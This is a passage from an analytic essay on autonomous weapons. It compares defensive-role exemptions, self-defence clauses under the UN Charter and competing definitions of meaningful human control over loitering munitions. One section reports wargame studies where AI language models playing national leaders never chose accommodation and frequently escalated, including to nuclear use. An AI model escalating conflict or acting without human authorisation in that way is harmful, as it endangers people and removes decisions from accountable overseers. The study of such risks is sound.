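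Vehicle protection systems work at much shorter distances. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect a rocket or grenade, and if its computer calculates that the projectile will hit the vehicle, the system fires a burst of small metal balls at it. The crew normally leaves Trophy on for a whole journey. Almost the only control they have is deciding whether to turn it on, knowing who may be walking beside the vehicle. A speaker told the meeting that nobody had reported civilian casualties from Trophy.

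The small drone interceptors that spread in 2025 and 2026 leave more to the operator. Ukraine's Sting is a fast quadcopter that chases long-range attack drones. Radar crews direct the pilot towards a drone, and the pilot flies the interceptor by video until it is close enough to ram the drone or explode beside it. Some other interceptors, such as the American-made Merops, can use onboard software to keep homing when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

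The Geneva definition excludes interceptors with only last-mile autonomy, which guide themselves to a target the operator has already chosen. It would cover an interceptor that takes off after a radar alert and picks a drone by itself. Autonomous Weapons Watch found no interceptors of this kind in routine use in August 2026, but large raids give armies a strong reason to build them.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

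The U.S. Department of Defense directive exempts a defensive weapon from both senior reviews if it meets these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It attacks only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence by intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

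The weapon must still pass the ordinary tests and legal review. Officials must also document that the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on whether its designer calls it defensive. If the Army wanted to use an exempt interceptor to find and attack supply lorries, the new use would need the senior review. The directive does not cover mines, which are often defensive.

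Offensive autonomous weapons are still allowed with senior approval, but the United States may not have fielded any yet. As of July 2026, Just Security had seen no report that the US had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although some projects could produce one, such as an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to an annotated comparison of the 2012 and 2023 versions by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). The 2012 directive's exemption covered fixed defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version widened it in two ways.

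It added networked defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the base or ship it protects. This makes military sense, because a battery some distance away may get a better shot. But the crew may know less about the airspace around a distant launcher than about the airspace around its own ship.

It also exempted supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, as long as they attack equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption makes an armed robot dog easier to develop.

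This second change weakens the original justification, because a robot has nobody on board who could die while an operator decides whether to fire. The clause also omits the condition that the weapon be intercepting an attack. A robot might therefore fire at both the incoming shell and the gun that threatens it, which may have a crew.

Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its senior reviews transparent and to limit waivers. This transparency would still reveal little about weapons that do not go through a senior review.

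The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026 gives manufacturers another reason to label their weapons defensive. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and sign an explanation for any request they reject. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo doesn't change the rules for using the weapons. Faster approval is reasonable for a net that catches small drones over a base, but riskier for software that an army could later install in an attack drone.

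### Where the line gives way

One speaker at the 2016 meeting said people would have to decide case by case whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. The following cases suggest he was right.

A drone interceptor based near a power station can defend it against attack drones. Its operators can also send it 20 kilometres past the front to hunt reconnaissance drones, and say that they are protecting their soldiers from the artillery those drones direct. With different recognition software, the same airframe might hunt lorries. An inspector who examined the aircraft on the ground could not tell which of these jobs it would do.

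The American company Anduril says an operator supervises its Altius drones and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. An army could change that practice without changing the drone's appearance, just as it could change an order to use an interceptor only for defence.

Defensive weapons also help attackers. A system that stops grenades lets a tank advance through a town it could not otherwise enter, and a fleet with good close-in guns can sail nearer to an enemy coast. Limiting autonomous weapons to defensive roles therefore does very little to make aggression harder. This is not a flaw if the rule is meant only to keep machines from killing the wrong people, because destroying a grenade in the air is equally harmless whichever side owns the tank.

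States can also interpret "stopping an attack" broadly. An army under shellfire could intercept the shells, destroy the guns firing them, or bomb the depot that supplies the guns. Each step prevents later shells from landing, but also moves the army's response further from the protected site and closer to people. The American phrase "to intercept" covers only the shells, and an international rule would need similar wording.

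Sentry guns are defensive in the ordinary sense, but they shoot at people. Israel's Sentry Tech is a gun on a fortified post that alerts a distant operator, who decides whether to fire. South Korea's Super aEgis II can attack by remote control or autonomously, according to the ICRC's background paper. However, a participant at the same meeting said that a person launched every attack by Korean sentry guns. The accounts may differ because the paper describes what the gun can do, while the participant described how soldiers used it.

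The speed argument gives little support to autonomous sentry guns. A guard has 40 seconds to assess someone running towards a fence from 200 metres away. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, about as long as the supersonic missile takes to reach the ship, but the driver may be a bomber or a frightened parent who has not seen the checkpoint. A short time to respond therefore justifies autonomous fire only if the target almost certainly has no innocent explanation.

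Crewed aircraft are the hardest case for a rule that otherwise works well in the air. Many missile-defence weapons can also attack aircraft and high-speed boats. An aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot aboard, so the American exclusion of human targets does not clearly protect the people inside. Air-defence crews have fatally misidentified aircraft, as in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns.

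Defenders often have more time against aircraft than against missiles. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second that appears on radar at 40 kilometres takes 160 seconds to arrive. A rule could require human approval before a weapon fires at anything that may carry people. This would slow the response to a bomber that appears suddenly from behind a hill, and the radar might not be able to tell a large drone from a small aeroplane.

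### Limits on target, place and duration

The main alternative is to limit what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long, whether its use is offensive or defensive. The ICRC's proposals take this approach, including by restricting targets to military objectives by nature, and the September 2026 elements contain a weaker version.

The good record of defensive systems does not show which approach is better. In 2016 the ICRC observed that many existing autonomous weapons are limited in several ways: they defend, attack objects, operate in simple surroundings or run for a short time. C-RAM has most of these limits, so its success cannot show whether it is safe because it defends a base or because it fires at mortar shells inside a calculated zone.

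The two rules produce different results in several cases. The alternative rule used in this comparison follows the ICRC in excluding human targets and requiring that civilians be absent.

| Case | Defensive roles only | Limits on target, place and duration | Which decides it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor hunting reconnaissance drones beyond the front | Unclear | Allowed in a set area and time if civilians are absent | The limits |
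| Protection system on an attacking tank | Allowed | Allowed only away from civilians | The limits, for bystanders; neither prevents aggression |
| Autonomous border sentry gun | Allowed unless the rule adds a ban on human targets | Forbidden | The limits |
| Enemy bomber with a crew | Allowed | Allowed, since the target is the aircraft | Neither, without a rule on crewed targets |
| Radar-hunting munition over empty sea | Forbidden | Allowed for a short search | The limits, if the aim is to protect civilians |
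| Missile battery above a city | Allowed | Forbidden on a strict reading | Defensive roles only |

A defensive-only rule judges weapons by their task rather than by their risk to civilians. It therefore forbids the radar-hunting munition, which poses little risk to bystanders because it attacks military equipment where no civilians are present, but allows a sentry gun beside a refugee route. Someone who wants to slow the spread of autonomous attack weapons might accept that result. The 2015 signatories perhaps would, because they feared an arms race as well as mistakes on the battlefield.

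A strict requirement that civilians be absent would rule out using a rocket-defence battery in a city, where people need it. Falling debris may kill some of the civilians below, but the rocket would probably kill more. Here the defensive task is a reason to accept a risk that would be unacceptable in an attack.

A workable exception would probably combine the two. It could let supervised weapons fire autonomously at munitions and uncrewed drones already flying towards a defended place, including above a city, and require a person to approve any shot at people or at a craft that may carry them. The 2012 American wording came fairly close, except in its treatment of crewed aircraft. The combined exception would also leave out the 2023 exemption for weapons that guard robots, at least where those weapons fire at anything other than an incoming munition or drone.

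A rule allowing autonomous weapons only in defensive roles would be hard to verify once interceptors can fly far from the site they protect. Observers can find a gun bolted to a ship and watch what it shoots at. With a mobile interceptor, they would need its flight records and software settings to know whether it was guarding a power station or searching for something to attack.

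## Whether a state's right of self-defence can set the limit

Under a rule based on a state's right of self-defence, unlike one that allows only defensive roles, whether a state may use autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on who started the war. An invader would have to switch off even the autonomous guns that protect its ships from missiles, while the invaded state could send autonomous drones to hunt tanks.

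The right of self-defence belongs to *jus ad bellum*, the law that determines whether a state may use force. IHL is separate and applies once a war has begun. Soldiers can obey IHL or commit war crimes whether or not their state went to war lawfully.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Self-defence is collective when a state helps another that is under attack. A state that invokes the right must report to the Security Council immediately, and may keep using force only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

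Not every illegal use of force is an armed attack. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reserved the term for the gravest forms of force and excluded frontier incidents. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. Uncrewed vehicles produce many borderline incidents. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recounts how a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 drone in March 2023, and the drone crashed in the Black Sea. The United States did not respond with force. An automatic system programmed to respond to any attack on American aircraft would have had to classify that collision within seconds.

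Customary law also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Israel Law Review, 2023), Kleczkowska divides necessity into three requirements: the state has no peaceful means of stopping the attack, it responds without undue delay, and it uses force only to end the attack. As an example of a doubtful purpose, she cites the American response to Cambodia's seizure of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975. American forces struck an airfield and naval facilities without any information about what had happened to the ship or its crew.

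Proportionality in IHL concerns the civilian harm from a single attack, while in the law of self-defence it concerns the whole response. Lawyers disagree about whether to compare that response with the scale of the original attack or with what it takes to stop that attack. In 2003 the ICJ found that the United States had responded disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other targets after a mine damaged one American warship. In 2005 it doubted that cross-border attacks could justify Uganda's capture of towns and airports hundreds of kilometres inside Congo.

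### May a state strike first?

Lawyers also disagree about how early a state may act. Suppose a government fears a missile attack by its neighbour. There are four main positions:

- It may respond only after a missile hits.
- It may respond once the neighbour launches, since the attack has begun even though nothing has landed.
- It may respond when a launch is imminent, for example when crews are fuelling missiles under orders to fire. This is anticipatory self-defence.
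- It may respond while the neighbour is still building missiles that it might use one day. This is preventive self-defence.

Automatic interceptors raise few legal problems because they act after a launch, and Kleczkowska calls their legality "indisputable". The dispute is mainly about the last two positions. The classic test of imminence comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who in 1841 required a threat that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This resembles the situation for which armies want autonomous weapons, but someone must first conclude that no time for deliberation remains, and an error by a machine at that step may start a war.

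The United States accepts anticipatory self-defence but has never adopted the preventive theory as law, according to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a Just Security article by a former drafter of American letters to the Security Council. In 1981 the United States joined a unanimous Council in condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility. In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration argued for adapting the idea of imminence to modern threats. But when the United States invaded Iraq the next year, its legal argument was that Iraq had breached a ceasefire resolution.

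Even a war that follows an obvious attack can raise hard legal questions. In *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, Kreß (2025) finds "genuine legal uncertainty" about Israel's use of force in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

### When nobody decides afresh

Kleczkowska argues that the law gives no reason to exclude autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. In her view, legality depends mostly on how people program a weapon and when they activate it. But necessity and proportionality depend on conditions at the time of the strike, and designers cannot foresee all of those conditions.

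Suppose a state under attack launches a munition to search for enemy radars for forty minutes, and the two governments agree a ceasefire after twenty. A strike in the thirtieth minute is no longer necessary, but the state cannot call off a munition that has no radio link. Automation makes it easy to respond promptly, but it also leaves less time for a protest or telephone call that might have made force unnecessary.

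Proportionality is harder still, because each weapon has information only about its own targets. If a hundred batteries automatically fire one shell back for every shell fired at them, each reply is modest, but together they may devastate a border district after what began as a skirmish. Someone has to keep track of the total and be able to stop the batteries.

Kleczkowska concludes that states can ensure compliance only in scenarios they have programmed, and should not use a weapon's autonomous functions for anticipatory or preventive strikes. Programmers would have to specify what counts as a threat, which data would prove it and when force had become the last resort. This is a persuasive objection to a machine that decides by itself that war is necessary, but a weaker one to a swarm launched on a cabinet's orders, because the ministers have then judged the necessity themselves. Kleczkowska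 expects that a person would have to authorise any such strike.

If a weapon struck first without an order, she thinks its state would normally be responsible for starting the conflict. She would excuse the state if the cause was a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data. This is a large exception, because an accidental war would probably begin in one of these ways.

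### Two clauses and four cases

A treaty could turn self-defence into a limit in at least two ways:

- The self-defence clause: "Only a state acting under Article 51 may use autonomous weapons."
- The first-strike clause: "No autonomous weapon may start hostilities."

The first-strike clause could bar only a weapon from starting a war on its own assessment, or it could also bar a government from using autonomous weapons in an opening attack that officials have ordered.

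| Case | Self-defence clause | First-strike clause |
|---|---|---|
| Radar software reports missiles that do not exist, and a battery automatically fires at the neighbour's launchers | A breach, since there was no armed attack, unless the law excuses an honest mistake | A breach on both readings |
| A government expects an attack at dawn and sends a swarm against its neighbour's airfields at midnight | Lawful only for those who accept anticipatory self-defence and believe the threat was imminent | Lawful on the narrow reading, a breach on the broad one |
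| An invaded state uses autonomous drones to retake occupied land | Lawful while the response is necessary and proportionate | Lawful, since hostilities have already begun |
| Two states at war each invoke Article 51 | Each considers itself entitled to use the weapons | Restrains at most the state that struck first, and only in its opening attack |

In the false alarm, the officers who switched on the battery would have thought they were complying with the self-defence clause, so that clause gives them no reason to set up the battery differently. The first-strike clause suggests an engineering rule that allows the automatic mode to shoot at incoming objects but requires a person to order any strike on the launchers.

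The broad reading leaves a loophole, because a government could fire one ordinary missile and release the swarm a minute later. Drafters could close it by barring whichever state struck first from using autonomous weapons for the rest of the war, but the two sides would then argue about which of them had struck first.

The longer an occupation lasts, the harder it is to say whether a counter-offensive is self-defence. After decades of ceasefire, an attempt to retake the land might count as new hostilities. When Azerbaijan retook land from Armenian forces in 2020, lawyers disagreed about whether it had the right to do so. Neither clause protects the civilians on occupied land, who are often citizens of the state that is trying to free it.

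### Almost everyone claims self-defence

It is almost normal for both sides in a conflict to invoke Article 51. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin said he had decided on the operation "in line with Article 51", according to Interfax's *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas*. Russia's report to the UN consists of the text of his address (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative*, 2022).

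In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), it invoked Article 51 and said it had acted to defend Israel and its own interests. Iran replied, in another letter in the United Nations files, that the claim had no legal basis and that the attack was an act of aggression.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Within three weeks, five states had claimed or reserved a right of self-defence in the same war:

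- Iran invoked it on the first day and named all bases of "hostile forces in the region" as legitimate targets, as Arab News' *Iran FM tells UN all military bases of ‘hostile forces’ legitimate targets* (2026) reports.
- Qatar, which Iran then attacked, reserved its right to respond under Article 51, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Third Identical Letter to UN and Security Council* (2026).
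- Britain wrote to the Council on 7 March. Iran's ambassador answered that British measures would amount to aggression, according to EghtesadOnline (2026).
- The United States set out its case in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026).
- Israel also invoked Article 51 by letter, as reported by Meletis (2026), in *The attack on Iran at the UN*.

Under the self-defence clause, each of the five could have considered itself free to use autonomous weapons. The Security Council could in theory decide who was right, but Russia and the United States can veto its decisions. The General Assembly voted 141 to 5 in March 2022 to deplore Russia's aggression, but it had no power to stop it.

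The American letter also shows how a government could evade the first-strike clause. It describes the February attack as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. If so, hostilities had begun before the attack, and no American weapon used in it could have started them. The Just Security article rejects this theory because the existence of an armed conflict does not settle whether a state may resort to force. It also notes that the US defense secretary had said the June 2025 strikes led to a ceasefire that ended the war.

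A more fundamental objection to the self-defence clause is that IHL binds attackers and defenders equally, giving soldiers on both sides the same duties and protections. If the rules on autonomous weapons depended on which side was in the right, each government would consider itself free to use the weapons and its enemy forbidden to. It could then treat the enemy's use of them as an excuse to break other rules.

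The clause would also put people at risk for their government's crime. An aggressor's ship may carry conscripts or prisoners of war, and they would lose the protection of its automatic guns. The clause is unlikely to deter aggressors, since a government willing to commit what the Nuremberg tribunal called "the supreme international crime" would hardly hold back to avoid breaking one more rule.

Drafters could meet part of this objection by placing the self-defence clause in the law on going to war. A state that used autonomous weapons in an illegal war would then owe reparations, but a sailor who switched on an autonomous gun would not have committed a crime. This would preserve equality between soldiers, but the clause would still require agreement about who started the war.

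### What a clause could still do

Supporters can reply that public justification has some value even when it is insincere. Because the United States had to write a letter, its critics had specific claims to test. A Just Security article found that the letter identified no armed attack by Iran on Israel and relied on events going back to 1979. The head of the US counterterrorism centre resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation to avoid taking part in what they considered an illegal war.

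None of this stopped the fighting. Still, a treaty could require states to report which armed attack they were answering and whether they had used autonomous weapons, which Article 51 does not require. Other governments could use these reports when deciding whether to lend bases or sell parts.

The first-strike clause would be most useful in peacetime, when nobody yet disputes whether there is a war. It could bar automatic systems from striking anything except an incoming object until a named official has confirmed an armed attack. States would give up little, since Kleczkowska thinks it highly improbable that any would let a machine decide to strike first. The clause would therefore be easier to agree on but less beneficial, except where owners have not realised that their systems could start a war.

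The ICJ considered a comparable question in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It found that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Proportionality did not by itself rule out using nuclear weapons in self-defence, but any use would also have to comply with IHL, and the judges thought it generally would not. The court left open whether nuclear use could be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on leaving this open, and the president cast the deciding vote.

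The opinion gives little support to the self-defence clause. In the Court's view, a state must both establish self-defence and comply with IHL. The Court left open one possible exception, for a state facing destruction. The clause, by contrast, would permit autonomous weapons in response to any armed attack.

The no-first-use pledges of China and India are a closer nuclear parallel to the first-strike clause. But a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a state that started a war with autonomous drones could claim that pilots had steered them.

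### Do automated forces escalate by accident?

How much the first-strike clause would achieve depends partly on how likely automated forces are to start or widen a war that nobody wants. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which fast machines react to each other before people can intervene.

A mistaken shot is more likely to lead to an exchange of fire if the other side replies automatically. Suppose rival forces meet 200 times a year and one encounter in 10,000 leads to a mistaken shot. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such shot is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the other side always replies automatically, the chance of an exchange of fire is the same. If a person decides, and holds back nine times in ten, it falls to about 2 per cent. Nobody has data on enough real encounters between autonomous forces to replace these invented numbers.

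For the 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND ran a war game in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced a dominant China, and all four had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that players' deliberate actions escalated the conflict in ways they had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. Yuna Wong, who led the study, had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that after the first human deaths it was "a different game".

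This was an exploratory game set in an imagined future, so its designers had to assume how the machines would behave. It shows a plausible way for a crisis to get out of control, but it cannot show how often that would happen.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. Occasionally the software replaced a player's action with a harsher one, and only that player knew it was an accident. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Time pressure changed the results, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one.

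In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) challenge the idea that escalation comes from the models themselves. They report that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. In their own tests, two nuclear states with a border dispute avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear attacks followed only when League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference between the two studies mattered.

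Both studies tested models acting as national leaders, a very different task from a drone's comparison of an image with a target profile. The studies are more relevant to software that advises a government on whether an attack is coming.

Past accidents give some reason for calm. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that accidents involving nuclear-armed states have often raised tensions but have not led to escalation. But people made the decisions in those cases, and their governments had spent heavily on preventing mistakes. CNAS agrees that few major wars have begun by accident but sees a higher risk between the United States and China, partly because firing missiles first at sea gives a large advantage.

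Governments may also give up control deliberately. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine Russia threatening nuclear use after invading Estonia. They found some, though somewhat inconsistent, evidence that a threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. The study covered only nuclear weapons, but RAND's players used autonomy for a similar purpose. A state that gains from seeming unable to stop its weapons has little reason to promise that a person will decide, and a first-strike clause would have to overcome this incentive.

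States can adopt smaller measures without agreeing about self-defence. CNAS proposes standard signals for uncrewed vehicles and a way to indicate that a state has lost control of one. Breaking Defense reports that experts who tried such rules in a tabletop exercise thought the United States and its allies should adopt them even if China refused.

### Keeping the weapons in the hands of states

The words "only a state" would be useful even without the reference to Article 51, because they would exclude armed groups, criminals and companies acting on their own account. A contractor operating a weapon under an army's command would presumably act for the state, but an oil company could not defend its refinery with autonomous interceptors unless the armed forces took charge of them.

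The word "state" also needs a definition. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one, so a literal reading would bar it from using autonomous drones against an invasion. Drafters could instead refer to armed forces under a government that controls territory, but some rebel movements would then claim to qualify.

A ban on armed groups possessing autonomous weapons would need a ban on transferring the weapons to them. In its March 2026 letter, the United States accused Iran of using Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis as proxies, and counted more than 100 attacks on Americans by Iranian forces and their partners between 2021 and 2024. The Just Security article objects that the letter did not explain why the groups' actions legally counted as Iran's own. A transfer ban would avoid that problem, because a state would breach it by delivering the weapons, regardless of who later decided to fire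 them. The September 2026 elements contain no such ban.

Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 set a precedent by requiring every state to prohibit armed groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those weapons need rare materials or specialised laboratories, but small attack drones can cost a few hundred dollars, and CNAS points out that autonomy is mostly software. An armed group could buy commercial drones and add a small computer with image-recognition software.

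Restricting autonomous weapons to states is therefore more realistic for large weapons, such as long-range munitions that home in on radars or batteries that intercept missiles. These need military sensors, explosives and trained crews, which export officials have some chance of controlling. For small drones, criminal laws could deter established manufacturers and let police arrest people before an attack, but they would not keep the technology from a determined group.

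## What makes human control meaningful

Most governments in the Geneva talks accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what counts as control. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers, military analysts and lawyers have proposed definitions, some of which would permit a deployment that others would forbid.

### A British promise and its loophole

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 note setting out his ministry's doctrine was less strict. It described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be legal if the system assessed the principles of the law appropriately.

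The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, criticised this position in April 2013. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, Article 36 argued, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- Information: the people responsible know enough about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason the system proposes a particular object as a target.
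- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A later background paper by Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and that a weapon operating for a long time may need a way for people to stop it. It also argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer duration always means less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land.

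### Twenty munitions in a 10-kilometre square

Suppose a commander sends twenty loitering munitions to attack armoured vehicles in a 10-by-10-kilometre area over two hours. An hour before launch, a reconnaissance drone filmed about a dozen enemy armoured vehicles there, along with a village and some farm machinery. Engineers have tested the munitions and the crew has trained with them. After launch, each munition dives on the first object that matches its target profile. The crew receives no pictures and cannot call the munitions back.

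The commander's information goes out of date quickly. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the square in 15 minutes, so everything in the film could have left, and other traffic could have come and gone several times, before the last munition strikes.

The deployment probably fails Article 36's requirements. A person started it and can answer for it, but nobody knows why a munition selected a particular object, and it is hard to call twenty strikes across 100 square kilometres an individual attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several targets, so the deployment might pass if the commander sent the munitions only into a wood where the drone had just filmed the vehicles, and only for ten minutes.

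### Informed decisions by trained people

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They proposed three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
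3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its users, so that people can control it effectively.

The first component excludes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, but includes a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too distant to see. Both rely entirely on sensors and computers, but the pilot understands the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether to fire.

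In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, set out a stricter standard, under which a commander must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre rejected this standard, arguing that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back.

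The twenty munitions clearly fail the committee's standard. They may pass Horowitz and Scharre's, since the commander makes a conscious decision, the weapon is tested and the crew is trained, but the commander may not have enough information to judge strikes up to two hours ahead. That would take a fresh look at the square just before launch, and figures on how often the munition mistakes farm machinery for armour. If both were reassuring, the deployment would probably pass even though nobody could stop it.

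The comparison with a rock is weaker than it looks, because a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower was looking, whereas a munition can hit something that arrived an hour after launch. Horowitz and Scharre list time limits among the measures that help people control a weapon, but do not say what the limit should be.

### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on theories of moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

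- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at a particular moment. A thermostat tracks its owner's wish for a warm room while the owner sleeps. But an operator may watch a weapon closely and still lack control if its behaviour does not track what the operator cares about and it moves too fast to stop.

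The deployment fails the tracking condition because the munitions respond only to shape and heat. The commander wants to destroy enemy armour, but also has reasons to spare a vehicle whose crew has climbed out with raised hands, or one with villagers sheltering beside it. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, provided the commander knows about this limitation and hasn't simply heard that the munitions "recognise tanks".

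To pass, the force could give an operator a video link and the power to stop each strike. It could also choose a place and time where surrender is unlikely and civilians are unlikely to be present, but it is debatable whether that would satisfy tracking, because the munition would still not respond to a surrender if one occurred. The account is also hard to use in weapons testing, because it sets no threshold for how many relevant reasons a system must respond to, or how reliably.

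### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate concentrates too much on the operator and the final moment of an attack. In NATO's targeting cycle, a commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and match weapons to them, the commander assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates chosen days earlier may know very little about the building below. Everyone who contributed to the attack shares control over it.

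On this view, whether the deployment passes depends on the decisions made before launch. It passes if headquarters selected the armoured force as a target, lawyers considered the village, and planners chose the munitions and their settings with both in mind. It fails if a crew with spare munitions picked the square on its own. The remedy would be to do the earlier work properly, and perhaps to launch four waves of five so that analysts can check the first strikes before approving more.

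In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a related Dutch proposal, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They partly accept it for targets that planners already know. But when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity, the planners have assessed only a category of target. The twenty munitions fall between these cases, because staff saw a dozen vehicles but the munitions will attack whatever armour is there later. Ekelhof's account is realistic about how armed forces work, but it gives less guidance on how much of the thinking may be done before launch.

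### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, treat control as a combination of three kinds of measure:

- Limits on the weapon's use: its targets, task, area, duration and effects, with a way to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- Limits on the environment, such as using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out during the operation.
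- Human–machine interaction, meaning that a user can supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Together, these limits should give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as the law requires. The deployment has some limits of the first kind, but no way to deactivate the munitions. It has no limits of the second or third kind, so with a village in the square it does not meet this standard.

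Human control could be meaningful if the commander moved the search area to empty land, kept civilians out, shortened the search and added a communications link for aborting strikes. These measures can partly substitute for one another. Because the report calls for intervention only where necessary, munitions over a sealed-off desert might need little supervision.

### Five levels and a defensive exception

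Amoroso and Tamburrini think it a mistake to look for one formula that fits every weapon. They want control to do three jobs: prevent a malfunction from harming protected people, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on what the mission is, where it happens and how the weapon works. They adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

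1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks within a mission defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may use lower levels of control only under internationally agreed exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people chose during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It is also the minimum for attacks on people, or on objects with people inside, in simple surroundings without civilians. Level 4 could be acceptable for purely defensive weapons, such as Iron Dome or MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from rockets and shells.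 Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons to move back towards levels 1 and 2.

The twenty munitions operate at level 5, so they fail the test of meaningful human control. They would pass at level 2, where an operator would choose targets from pictures of the vehicles the munitions found. If the same munitions circled the commander's own base and attacked only incoming drones, level 4 would probably be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini later limited this exception to weapons that target objects.

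An early version of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could search a designated area for vehicles by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this. In 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

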